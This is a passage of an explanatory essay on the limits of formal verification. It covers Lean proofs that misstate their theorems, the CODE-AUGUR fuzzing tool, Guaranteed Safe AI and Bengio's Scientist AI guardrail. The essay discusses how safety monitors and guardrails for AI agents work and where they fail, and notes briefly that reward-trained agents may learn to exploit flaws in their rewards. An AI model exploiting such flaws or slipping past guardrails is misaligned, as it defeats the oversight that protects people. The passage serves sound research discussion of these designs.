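This is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice the mistake, because they couldn't prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If somebody added the condition "a < 0", the theorem would be trivially true, because no natural number is below zero, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

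For the Riemann hypothesis this risk is small. Apart from the definition of the zeta function, Mathlib's version is a single sentence: if the function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a known exception (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. Other theorems need far more definitions. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has had formally proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would usually have made the theorem false.

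A published proof may also come with code that proves something else. Of the 290 papers with code in OpenAI's October release, Buzzard counted about 38 whose Lean code does not even state the main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily have thought that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

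Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow did not correspond to the Lean proof published with it. If the Lean statement is right, the theorem is still true, but Lean has not checked the written argument that mathematicians will study. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee faithful translation from prose to Lean in every case, so somebody has to compare the two versions, even if most translations are faithful.

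### Assumptions that a program tries to break

A program is a formal object, but it has to handle files and messages from the outside world, and nobody has written down everything it should do. Fully proving a program correct therefore takes a lot of work, but a programmer can still state a single assumption as an executable assertion, a line of code that stops the program if the assumption is false.

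Luo and colleagues at the National University of Singapore had a language model write such assertions and a second tool try to break them. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* illustrates their system, CODE-AUGUR, with a bug in Little CMS, a widely used colour-management library. Each point in an image has one or more channels, such as red, green and blue. The library checks that an image's format suits its colour space, but a wildcard setting skips the comparison of channels. A malicious file can use this to declare 13 channels where the library expects one. The error becomes visible only later, when code in a different file tries to read 13 values from a space meant for 4 bytes.

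A model that reads the check will probably conclude that the code is safe. CODE-AUGUR makes it write down why, in this case as:

```
assert(fmt.channels == cs.channels);
```

A fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs, then tries to make the assertion fail. An ordinary fuzzer gets no feedback from a wrong number of channels, because the program doesn't crash at that point. CODE-AUGUR's fuzzer measures how close each input comes to breaking the assertion and keeps altering the closest ones. If an input breaks the assertion, the model has to decide whether the code is wrong or the assertion was too strict.

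On two sets of known bugs, the system found 34% to 370% more bugs than other AI agents. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. The assertions stay in the code, where they can be more useful than the original bug report. In GPSD, software for satellite receivers, one assertion required the number of visible satellites to be smaller than the space reserved for them. The maintainers had fixed an overflow in one function, but the assertion showed that about ten other parts of the program could still cause it.

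If a fuzzer fails to break an assertion, that does not prove the assertion always holds. Most of the assertions are simple limits on one or two numbers, and together they do not guarantee that the whole program is correct. If the model's interpretation of the code is wrong, its assertion may make that error permanent.

Even a complete proof does not rule out bugs outside the part of a program it covers. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions about other parts, including the specifications, the verification tools and the code that connected the systems to the network and the disk.

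### Where exact copies end

Davis and colleagues predicted this pattern in 1993. A computer can represent a mathematical object exactly, because the object has no properties beyond its definition. Lean's 7, for example, is the number itself, so it can't differ from what it represents. A physical object always has properties that its representation leaves out, so the only completely accurate representation of it is the object itself. Sound inference about physical objects can therefore guarantee only that any error didn't come from the inference.

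Davis and colleagues conclude that if some errors are inevitable anyway, using an inference method that is not always valid adds one more source of error rather than sacrificing perfect accuracy. The added error may be worth accepting if the method is much faster or covers much more.

Their argument shows that a broad enough reasoner will eventually be wrong, but not how soon or how badly. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by about 7 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice that rate, or about 29 metres. An engineer who is unsure of the brakes can assume a rate of only 5, which gives 40 metres. The model is now less accurate, but a proof that the car always keeps 40 metres clear holds for any brakes that slow it at a rate of 5 or more. On ice, where the rate might fall to 1, the car needs 200 metres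 and the proof no longer applies. The engineer cannot learn from the proof whether there will be ice.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes to protect people from powerful AI systems in roughly this way, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a quantitative bound, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the car, the world model would be the equations of braking, the specification would be the rule that it must not hit anything, and the verifier's output would be the proof about 40 metres.

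Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world, that threats involving human bodies or societies are too complex to model physically, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely. An AI system that designs molecules, for example, would need a model of what each molecule does in the body.

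Dalrymple and colleagues allow the model to be inexact. It may be deliberately cautious, like the engineer's figure for the brakes, and it may give ranges or probabilities where people are uncertain. They expect AI to help build such models and people to inspect them. Under Dalrymple's plan for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a simpler and more cautious controller takes over if observations stop matching the model's predictions. This would help a car that can detect ice in time, but it would not help if the first sign of trouble were the harm itself.

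Specifying harm is a separate difficulty. Engineers already specify limits for a power grid's frequency, but there is no comparable formula for "Do not manipulate the user". A formula that covers only some kinds of manipulation would miss the others, just as a permission rule that blocks one way of deleting a folder leaves other ways open. The proposal suggests starting with narrow tasks, where acceptable behaviour is easier to define. This is reasonable, but it leaves out general-purpose assistants, which work on whatever people ask.

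The approach was still a research programme in 2026. That year's advances in Lean help mainly with the verifier, since models can now write very long formal proofs. They do little for the other two parts, because a proof checker cannot determine whether a world model fits the world or whether a specification covers every harm.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has since proposed a design that relies more on probabilities than on proofs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) calls it Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another answers questions by taking all of those theories into account. The system has no goals of its own in the world. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's next action would cause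 harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

Suppose that the guardrail has two theories about an action. It gives the first a probability of 0.9, and according to that theory the chance of harm is 0.001. It gives the second a probability of 0.1, and there the chance of harm is 0.2:

```
0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209
```

If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on its most probable theory would have allowed it. In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues studied an even more cautious rule, which uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. In this example, that rule would give an estimate of 0.2.

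This is a better answer to Davis and colleagues than a single world model, because the system allows for some of its theories being wrong. It still fails if every theory leaves out the same danger, since averaging cannot add a possibility that none of them contains. The calculation also can't be done exactly for realistic problems, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the approximation should improve with more computation, whereas an agent trained to pursue rewards may get better at exploiting their flaws.

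The guardrail's question can be written in English, so nobody has to write a formula for harm, but the guardrail then has to interpret the word "harm". It can consider several interpretations and block any action that is harmful under a plausible one, but this also blocks many useful actions. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the design. Like Guaranteed Safe AI, the design was still a research programme in 2026.

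### Are symbols easier to oversee?

Both proposals assume that people can inspect at least part of what the system treats as true. A single rule is easier to read than a block of weights, but that advantage shrinks as rules accumulate. Reading Cyc's 30 million assertions at ten seconds each, eight hours a day, would take more than 28 years, and the reader would still not know what the assertions imply together. Suppose one of the firm's rules gives everyone in Porto 24 June off, and another gives nobody on the support rota a day off in June. Each rule is sensible, but if Carla is in Porto and on the rota, they contradict each other. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction.

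The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Every line is in a formal language with an exact meaning, but nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly in a hurry could cause lasting damage.

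People could nevertheless approve the proof within a day, because they didn't have to read it. They only had to understand one short statement and its definitions, and trust the checkers. The work of oversight therefore depends less on how much symbolic material a system contains than on how much people have to read to know what the checker has established. That is a sentence and a few well-known definitions for the Riemann hypothesis, but thousands of lines for the classification of the finite simple groups. Cyc has no short statement of what its assertions are supposed to achieve together, so people would have to judge them one by one.
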